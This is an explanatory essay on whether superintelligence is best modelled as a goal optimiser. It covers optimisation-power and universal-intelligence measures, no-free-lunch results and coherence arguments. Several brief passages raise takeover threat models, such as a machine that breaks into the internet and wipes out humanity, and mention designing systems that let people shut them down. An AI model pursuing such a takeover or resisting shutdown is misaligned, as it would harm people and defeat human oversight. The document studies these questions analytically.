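# Superintelligence as a very capable optimiser, and the objection that success takes many virtues

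## What are the optimiser model and the "many virtues" critique?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human one. Much of the writing about it, in philosophy and AI safety research, describes it as an optimiser, a system that chooses actions so that the world ends up ranking high by some goal. In this model, the goal could be almost anything, and intelligence is the ability to achieve it, so a more intelligent system can bring the world closer to its goal against stronger resistance. Critics reply that "more intelligence" is not a clear direction of improvement, and that getting things done takes a mix of traits, of which cleverness is only one. The "many virtues critique" is a label for these replies.

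### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of superintelligence before the word was in use. His 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. That condition is often left out when Good is quoted, though Gizmodo includes it.

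Good compared machines with people activity by activity, without proposing a scale of intelligence. His intelligence explosion also depends on only one activity, the design of machines. He saw human and machine abilities as different in kind, with machines faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people more imaginative.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" its modern meaning. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. Most people now use the wording from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Neither definition settles how to compare a system that is far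 ahead of humans in one domain and barely ahead in another with a system that is moderately ahead in both.

When Bostrom reasons about what a superintelligence would do, he uses a narrower sense of intelligence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines it roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition does not mention general wisdom or social skills, but it is easy to slide from the narrow sense to the broad one without noticing. Superb planning does not by itself make a machine better than people in virtually all domains, and whether it would bring the other abilities with it is an empirical question.

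Bostrom's book also divides superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises:

- **Speed:** the system does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective:** the system consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better.
- **Quality:** the system carries out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans manage tasks that are beyond other animals.

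The notes compare the three forms of superintelligence to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. The forms suit different work. A person running at ten times normal speed would presumably find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom separates direct reach, the tasks a system can do as it stands, from indirect reach, the tasks it could do after building other systems. The three forms differ in direct reach, but he thinks their indirect reach is the same because each could eventually produce the other two.

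Human organisations are the obvious test case for collective superintelligence. In 1998 Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community did not count as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and a single human brain outperforms them in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence, but says Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any current human group.

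### What an optimiser is

A car's navigation system is a small optimiser. The driver enters an address, and the software compares possible routes and picks the one with the shortest travel time. If a road closes, it picks another route. A passenger who knows the address can predict where the car will end up without knowing which turns it will take.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks it is useful to call a system an optimiser when its goal is a better guide to what will happen than its inner workings are. His example in *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone playing against it will find it much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves or the final position of the pieces. With billiard balls, by contrast, one has to follow the collisions to know where the balls will come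 to rest.

The other part of the idea is that good outcomes are rare. Almost none of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would produce a vehicle, and almost any rearrangement of its air conditioner's parts would stop the air conditioner working. The Corolla's designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space of possible arrangements. *Optimisation power* measures how small the target is, and Yudkowsky offers a formula for it. The Corolla is still not optimal, since safer and faster cars are possible. The process behind a design also doesn't have to be a mind. Natural selection hits small targets too, though Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards because it uses vastly more time and material than engineers do. He reserves "intelligence" for efficient optimisation.

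Yudkowsky talks about optimisation rather than intelligence because, he argues, a discussion of the danger does not need the word "intelligence". If a machine breaks into the internet, builds molecular weapons and wipes out humanity, the outcome is the same whether or not the machine was "really" intelligent.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) worry more about what people associate with the word "intelligence". They report that laypeople associate it with being clever and creative, but also with being self-confident, socially competent, energetic and careful, and that they associate a lack of it with dishonesty and unreliability. The associations vary between cultures. Chinese people tend to include modesty and perseverance, and Africans tend to stress social competence. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that people like intelligence and so credit intelligent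 beings with other traits they like. AI researchers do this too. For example, J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out to be more moral than humans, and cited as partial evidence the finding that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes.

Their remedy is to write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence". The term means a machine that is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. It doesn't imply that the machine is honest, modest or even sentient. A superoptimiser that aims to make paperclips will be very good at making them, and there is no reason to expect it to stop out of modesty.

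On the lay list, modesty and honesty mostly benefit other people, while carefulness, energy, perseverance and social competence help their owner to reach goals. A machine that is "very capable of achieving its goals" must by definition have the second group of virtues, or something that does the same job, wherever its goals require them. So nobody can object that a superoptimiser would fail for lack of perseverance, because a machine that failed in that way would not be a superoptimiser. But the definition leaves open whether improving a machine's prediction and planning would turn it into one. Most of the critics' objections concern this gap between Bostrom's "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which is an ability, and optimisation power, which is a result.

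### Goals on a separate axis

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. An extremely intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. He allows for weak exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complicated goal. His orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence the goal they want, or that every intelligent system has exactly one goal. But the graph treats intelligence as a single quantity, which the critics dispute.

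### The critique

The critique has no canonical text, and its proponents don't all raise the same objections. "Virtue" here has its old, broad sense of a quality that makes its owner good at something, so courage is a virtue in a burglar as well as in a firefighter.

In a strong version of the critique, "intelligence" covers many separate abilities. A brilliant mathematician can be a poor judge of people, and there is no single scale on which to rank her against a shrewd negotiator who cannot do algebra. So "a thousand times more intelligent than a human" does not yet have a clear meaning. Success also takes not only thinking but judgement about which aims are worth the effort, persistence after the first plan fails, the courage to act on incomplete information, and the trust of whoever controls the money, the laboratories and the votes. A shortage of any one of these can limit what a person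 or machine achieves, even if the others are plentiful. A machine could therefore become far better at prediction and planning without being able to achieve much more.

Under the critique, machines could have the other virtues, but intelligence does not guarantee them, so anyone who predicts a machine with overwhelming power has to explain where those virtues would come from. Psychology offers a standard reply to the claim that mental abilities are separate, which is that people's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, a pattern summarised statistically by the g factor. Even if that reply works, the claim that success takes many virtues could still be right.

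### Five claims that people run together

The computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked several of these ideas at once when he reviewed Bostrom's book. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, took Bostrom to predict an "almost omnipotent" superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), he also attributed to Bostrom the view that intelligence is "a potentially infinite quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value". MIRI replied that these claims are stronger than Bostrom's own, since he says neither that intelligence can be infinite nor that it can produce omnipotence. Being one-dimensional, being infinite and conferring omnipotence are three different properties, though, and a defence against one charge is no defence against the others. It helps to pull the claims apart:

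1. **One quantity.** A single number ranks any two systems by intelligence.
2. **General.** The same intelligence serves many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
3. **Unlimited.** Intelligence can keep growing, with no ceiling.
4. **Enough for power.** A system with enough intelligence can get its way in the world, whatever else it lacks at the start.
5. **One consistent goal.** A very intelligent system pursues a single goal and does not waver between several.

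A person can accept that intelligence is a single quantity but deny that it is general. Chess ratings place every player, human or machine, on one scale, but we can't use them to judge who could run a restaurant. Someone might hold that every measure of intelligence is similarly exact but applies to only one type of problem.

Someone can believe in general intelligence without believing that intelligence is unlimited. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that in every cognitive domain is either better than all humans by a significant margin or at least optimal. He includes "optimal" because in games like tic-tac-toe a careful human already plays perfectly, so no machine can do better. Someone might suspect that many practical problems also leave little room to improve on human performance, and still believe that one general ability handles all of them.

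Even if intelligence has no ceiling, it might not be enough for power. A reader who commented on *Optimization* pointed out that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he would probably get no further than a litter, or maybe a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that some feats need more than one mind, and said that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science". The opposing intuition comes from looking at the whole species instead of one person. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to its muscles or teeth.

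Humanity also shows how someone could accept that intelligence is enough for power but reject the claim about one consistent goal. Even if intelligence put humans in charge of the planet, they got there while wanting many different things, and Bostrom himself remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals and values drift. Conversely, Deep Blue had a single fixed goal but no power over anything except a chessboard.

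## Can an optimiser's power be put in one number?

There are two main attempts to express in one number how well a system achieves its goals. Yudkowsky's optimisation power scores a single result by how rarely a result at least that good would occur without optimisation. Universal intelligence scores an agent by its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate. Both formulas require someone to make choices before they give a definite answer, and different choices can change which system scores highest.

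### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs two ingredients: the system's ranking of the possible outcomes, and a way to measure the space of outcomes, which for a finite list can be a simple count. The calculation goes like this:

1. Rank every possible outcome from best to worst by the system's goal.
2. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, including that one.
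3. Divide by the total number of outcomes.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the result.

If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system gets the best one, the share is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. The second best of eight outcomes gives a share of 2/8, or 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits is about one in a million. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, because the shares get extremely small. Yudkowsky points out, for example, that you would need far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

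The score also measures how unlikely a result this good would be if no optimiser were at work, so a high score is evidence that there is one. But this only works if you know the goal in advance. If you flip a coin 30 times and get a random-looking string, you could claim afterwards that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string, and credit it with 30 bits. To rule this out, Yudkowsky requires that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is shorten your description of what you observe by more than the claim itself adds, which a claim about a single string of coin flips doesn't do.

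A high score can also come from luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million scores about 23 bits. To score the decision instead of the luck, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, averages the bits over all the outcomes an action might lead to. If winning and losing are the only two outcomes, buying a ticket then scores almost nothing.

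### What the bits depend on

The ranking matters most, because the formula measures only how high the outcome falls in it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. About half the outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can never score more than about one bit. It could vaporise the coin and then build a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery that captures a star's energy) to power its search for proof that the coin is really gone. Its score would still be one bit, because the formula leaves out the Dyson sphere, which is what would matter to the AI's neighbours.

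A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores about 0.6 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. A utility function captures these differences by giving each outcome a number for how good it is. But utility has no natural zero or unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a measure of optimisation shouldn't change when someone switches scales. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring utility from the worst outcome up. That solves the scale problem, but the score then depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The review lists the requirements for a measure and describes the search for one as ongoing.

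The score also depends on the measure over outcomes. One commenter on the review noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If we count all outcomes equally, the two tacos can get the same score. We could instead weight outcomes by how likely they are if the system does nothing. If a taco would turn up anyway with probability 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, the Berkeley taco scores 2 bits and the desert taco about 20. This is more sensible, but someone has to supply the default probabilities. Anyone who knows that tacos are unlikely in deserts already knows most of what makes the task hard, and the commenter thought that finding these probabilities was basically the whole problem.

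Finally, the formula ignores how much effort the system used. Suppose a program knows nothing about a problem, tries 1,000 outcomes at random and keeps the best. It will typically score around 10 bits, or around 30 with a billion tries. An expert who goes straight to an equally good answer gets the same score as the program. Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks that each require 10 million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output has to be an MP3 file of a nice song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though a few lines of code solve the first task and the second is hard. Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people see the short program at once. For a mind that could only guess at random, it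 would be harder than the second. He thinks humans are impressed by a more complicated quantity, which would have to be defined in terms of optimisation power.

The same gap exists between people. One reader wrote that a village idiot who is told the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has far more optimisation power than Einstein. Another reader described the reverse case, a brilliant AI on a computer with sensors but no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It can't steer anything, so it scores zero. For Yudkowsky, intelligence also has to be efficient and work across many domains, so he doesn't equate it with bits in a single domain. But he gives no formula for this broader notion, and says that nobody can calculate even the optimisation power exactly for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the optimisation measure as an ideal standard for judging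 cruder methods.

Some philosophers conclude from cases like the bank password that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, such as its tools, its language and the people around it, and not to the agent itself. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, compare the ability to perform tasks to the way a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together although none of them can do it alone. They infer that different agents' intelligence cannot be compared on one scale.

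The first part of this seems right about optimisation power, but the inference is too quick, because some agents lose much more power than others when the context changes. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of changing the rules of chess. Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Both face the same change, so the difference must have something to do with the players.

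### Averaging over every environment

Legg and Hutter build their measure on that idea. They collected expert definitions of intelligence and summarised them in one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of it mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format. The goal is part of the environment, which determines what earns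 a reward.

The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- **π** is the agent, which means any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is one environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Chance is allowed, as long as the probabilities are computable.
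- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. This is its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the final score.

The weights have to be unequal, because equal weights on an infinite list of environments can't add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then gives 58, which counts as wrong only because the formula is needlessly complicated.

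Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because chess, where it is superb, has a small weight and it gets little reward in other environments. A very basic learning program, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, would beat it. A program that remembers two steps instead of one would score higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead would score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, has the highest score. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suggest that humans may be so specialised for processing their own senses that some learning algorithms could score close to them.

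The score depends only on behaviour. Legg and Hutter say that creativity, emotion and consciousness count to the extent that they affect an agent's performance in some environment. If persistence helps an agent earn more reward, it raises the agent's score. So the formula, like the definition of a "superoptimiser", covers many of the virtues that the critics care about.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Legg and Hutter deliberately leave out efficiency. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

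### The weights decide the ranking

The weights matter as soon as each of two agents is better at something. Take three environments and two agents:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A's score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agent B's score | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| First set of weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second set of weights | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the first set of weights, A gets 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.625, and B gets 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, so A ranks higher. With the second set, A gets 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.45, and B gets 0.125 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.625, so B ranks higher, although neither agent has changed. The order would be the same under any weights only if one agent did at least as well as the other in every respect.

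Program length sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The first set corresponds to programs of 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the second to programs of 2, 1 and 2 bits. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The chess environment takes a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, but it might take thousands in another. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a *reference machine*. This is a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

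Changing the reference machine raises Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program. That is harmless for many purposes, but Legg and Hutter's measure uses this complexity as an exponent, so a shift of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if people use simple reference machines. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure needs an explicit constraint on the machine to be unbiased.

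Hutter himself later helped to show how bad the problem can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly wider class of environments, and allow any weights that come from a universal machine, so every environment keeps some positive weight. For each such set of weights there is an AIXI that gets the highest possible score. They prove three things, for every number ε above zero, however small:

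- Given any set of weights, there is a second set such that the AIXI built for the second scores less than ε above the lowest possible score on the first.
- Given any AIXI, there is a set of weights on which it scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- Given any agent that a computer can run, there is a set of weights on which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.

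The proof of the second result uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and all the others share the remaining 1%, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The third result shows that, under some weights, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible intelligence score. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

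It is hard to rule out such perverse machines as unnatural, because it is hard to say what a natural machine is. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and they describe an attempt by Markus Müller to solve the problem. He looked at how easily universal machines can imitate one another and hoped that a unique weighting of the machines would emerge, but he found that none exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short translation programs, but then someone has to choose the ordinary machine. It's also doubtful that this would exclude the worst cases, because by Leike and Hutter's bounds the translation program for a rigged machine is long mainly when the favoured agent is complicated, and "do nothing" is simple.

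These results show what *some* weights can do. They don't show that using two ordinary programming languages would lead to very different judgements of real agents. Legg and Hutter expect that it mostly wouldn't, and they could still be right. But no theorem supports that expectation, and it is difficult to check because nobody can compute the score. Legg and Hutter suggest an approximate test that would generate environments at random, run the agent in each, and weight the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) took up that problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test isn't straightforward.

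A more basic disagreement is over whether simplicity should set the weights at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even with a perfect reference machine, someone who cares about hospitals and elections might ask why success there should count for less than success in a tiny artificial game with a shorter program.

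A single score also requires a choice about how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and a second that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 turns the second leads by about 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter don't want to pick a time horizon, so they admit only environments whose total reward is at most 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, so how much patience is worth depends on how the environments are weighted.

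### No free lunch

If the set of possible problems is finite and each gets equal weight, no search method is better than any other, even though equal weights might seem fair. David Wolpert and William Macready published the theorems behind this "no free lunch" result in 1997.

A small case with two boxes shows why. Each box may or may not contain a coin, so there are four possible worlds. Whichever box you open first, you find a coin in two of the four. The result doesn't help you predict what is in the other box, which has a coin in half of the remaining worlds. The theorems extend this to much larger problems. If we average over all possible ways to assign values to the places one could look, any two search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well.

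Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have argued that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem requires all problems to be weighted equally, which their measure doesn't do. That answers the objection to the formula but doesn't justify the unequal weights. The better reply is that the problems people and machines face have some order, while almost all of the problems in the theorem's average are pure noise. Objects mostly stay where you left them, and a bridge design that held yesterday will probably hold tomorrow. If coins turn up more often in left boxes, the person who starts on the left does better. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes the same point in physical terms: thought would be useless in a universe of maximum disorder, and ours is not like that. Yudkowsky adds that optimisation would be just as futile for a mind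 with completely disordered preferences, even in an orderly universe.

So the theorems give no reason to think that a generally capable machine is impossible. But the world could have structure without any one method being able to exploit all of it. Chess, protein folding and office politics each have plenty of structure, and exploiting it might take three quite different methods. Hibbard proved a no free lunch result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure, and took it as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

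### Skill, or how quickly one learns it

The measures so far score a system on its success, regardless of how it achieved it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that this is a mistake. Engineers can get as much skill as they like at a given task, either by building knowledge into the system or by giving it unlimited training data. You can then infer very little from that skill about how the system would handle something new.

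For example, a person who plays chess well must have learned to, so we can reasonably guess that they could learn other difficult things too. We can't make the same guess about a chess program because, on Chollet's account, the intelligence was in the engineers who wrote it. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

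He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. If two systems reach the same level on the same tasks, the one that started with less built-in knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent. Tasks count for more the less they resemble what the system has already met. He also proposes a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). It assumes only basic knowledge of the kind he thinks humans are born with, so that people and machines start from roughly the same place.

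Chollet's definition explains better than Legg and Hutter's why a chess program seems unintelligent even when it wins. But someone still has to decide which tasks are in scope, how to measure prior knowledge, and how unfamiliar a task must be to count as new. Chollet is open about one of these choices, stating that ARC aims at a *human-like* form of general intelligence.

It is also less clear that efficiency matters to the argument about superintelligence. A machine that can run a successful company is just as serious a competitor even if it needed a million times more training data than a human manager. Chollet's measure does matter in situations for which no training data exists, such as a new kind of war or an unexplored branch of physics. A system that relied on large amounts of training data to acquire its skills might get stuck there when an efficient learner might not.

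### What follows from having a number

Despite these difficulties, "more intelligent" still has a meaning. Once we choose a reference machine, universal intelligence gives every agent a definite score, so a single scale for very different minds is possible in principle. It is harder to know what we can infer from an agent's position on that scale.

A single score doesn't imply a single ability behind it. A points total ranks decathletes well, but a decathlete can raise it by throwing the javelin further without running any faster. Similarly, an agent's universal intelligence rises when the agent improves in any environment, for any reason. We can't tell from the formula whether its abilities rise together, because that depends on how minds and machines work.

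These scales also have upper limits. Universal intelligence can't exceed 1, so if a person scored 0.01, no machine could be more than 100 times as intelligent. Optimisation power has a limit too in any problem with a finite number of outcomes, which is why the AI with the coin couldn't exceed one bit. People who use phrases like "a thousand times smarter than us" must be referring to some other quantity, but they rarely say which.

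A high score is even weaker evidence of power in the real world. Suppose the shortest program for some environment is 100 bits long. Its weight is then 2^(−100), so an agent that fails there completely loses less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a point. A world with markets, armies and eight billion people presumably needs a much longer program. An agent could therefore get almost the best possible score and still be helpless in our world. Legg and Hutter would answer that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, and that it would be strange if ours were an exception. That may be right, but it depends on an uncertain assumption about how such agents generalise.

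Both formulas also need a goal. Yudkowsky's uses a fixed ranking of outcomes, and Legg and Hutter's uses a stream of rewards. If someone switches within a week from wanting to be a doctor to wanting to be a sailor, their optimisation power is undefined until an observer chooses which of the two rankings to use.

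## Would a superintelligence act as an optimiser of a single goal?

Being good at reaching goals is different from pursuing one goal consistently. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls a system "supercoherent" if it behaves much more consistently than any person or institution. He points out that the usual story about a superintelligence with the wrong goal assumes supercoherence as well as intelligence. The main reason to expect intelligence and supercoherence to go together is a family of decision-theory arguments known as coherence arguments.

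### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it currently owns A. A dealer offers to swap A for C if the agent adds a pound. The agent prefers C, so it pays. It then pays another pound to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now owns A again but is three pounds poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

Philosophers call this a money pump. A money-pump argument for a rule of rationality is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent that broke the rule could end up paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adds that this must be possible even if the agent knows in advance which choices it will face. No dealer is needed, since someone with circular preferences about three cities would lose money to removal firms without anyone trying to cheat them.

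People who apply this to AI reason that a superintelligence would notice any waste of resources that we could notice, and would correct the preferences that caused it. After enough corrections, its choices would all be consistent with one another, and it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

The last step relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are options that give each possible outcome a known probability. The theorem assumes four things about the agent's preferences:

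1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z, and likewise for indifference.
3. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
4. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after we mix the same chance of Z into both.

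If all four hold, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. For example, suppose an agent prefers Rome to Paris and Paris to staying at home. We set Rome at 1 and home at 0. If the agent is indifferent between a certain trip to Paris and a lottery with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, Paris gets 0.7. We can then predict that the agent will choose Paris over a coin toss between Rome and home, which has an average utility of 0.5. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, but once we have picked them, the agent's preferences fix all the other numbers.

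In this argument, "one goal" means one consistent set of trade-offs. A utility function that gives points for friendship, music and clean rivers satisfies the theorem just as well as one that counts paperclips. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything for the theorem to hold.

The theorem also doesn't give an agent a reason to meet the four conditions. Money pumps are meant to provide one, but the swap example only rules out cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, also violates transitivity. The dealer can exploit this agent only if it agrees to give up A for C, and it has no reason to agree.

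### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts the mathematics but denies that we can infer much from it about what a superintelligence would do. A robot arm that twitches at random for a year maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that exact history of the world and 0 to every other. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that the same construction works for anything an agent might do.

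It even works for the agent with circular preferences. If the agent cares only about what it owns at the end, it wasted three pounds, but if it enjoys swapping, it bought three swaps at a pound each. We can't call its behaviour wasteful without assuming something about what it wants.

So the prediction that a superintelligence will maximise some utility function rules out nothing by itself. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between this kind of consistency and having goals. One way to restore the connection is to allow only utility functions that depend on how the world ends up. Another is to require the function to be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it explains, which resembles Yudkowsky's rule for claims about what a mind wants.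 "Win at chess" is short and explains much of what Deep Blue does, whereas the twitching arm's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches.

Restrictions like these give the prediction real content, but they are assumptions about what AI systems will care about, and anyone who uses them has to defend them separately.

### Declining to rank

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that people mistakenly cite certain theorems to support the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy worse than some available alternative. According to Thornley, the mistake went uncorrected for more than a decade, even though anyone can find it by looking up the theorems.

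His objection concerns completeness. Suppose someone has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and prefers neither. She isn't indifferent, because then an extra €100 a year from the Lisbon employer would make her prefer Lisbon, and it doesn't. Now suppose she holds the improved Lisbon offer. She might swap it for Oslo, since she prefers neither, and then swap Oslo for the original Lisbon offer for the same reason. She would then be €100 a year worse off.

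She can protect herself by making it a rule never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She gave up the improved Lisbon offer, so she refuses the original one and stays with Oslo. She has no preference between Oslo and the original Lisbon offer, so refusing doesn't leave her with an option she likes less.

Not everyone accepts that incomplete preferences are safe. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, holds that they leave an agent open to money pumps because they are incomplete. He also argues that any plausible decision theory for such agents will violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse. The disagreement about money pumps seems to depend on whether a rational agent may let the options it has given up restrict what it does next. That question matters less to an engineer, who could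 build a machine that keeps a record of those options.

Other critics have asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. A board of directors that acts only when every member agrees is a fairly good example. If half the directors want the new office in Lisbon and half want it in Oslo, the board ranks neither city above the other, and a small discount on the Lisbon rent won't change that. The board can still run a large company. As long as each director is consistent and every trade needs unanimous approval, no series of trades can leave the board with something that all the directors like less than what they had at the start.

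*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blogger's review of Gustafsson's book, notes that the book's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume a further condition, that preferences are complete. The review also mentions proposals to deliberately give AI systems incomplete preferences, as a partial solution to the problem of designing machines that let people shut them down.

### A pressure, and how far it goes

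Even if no theorem forces a machine to be consistent, inconsistency is still wasteful. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues against Shah that coherence arguments give a system some push towards consistency. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that we cannot infer a disaster without knowing how strong that push is. How fast a given system would become more consistent, and how consistent it would have to be to become dangerous, are both empirical questions.

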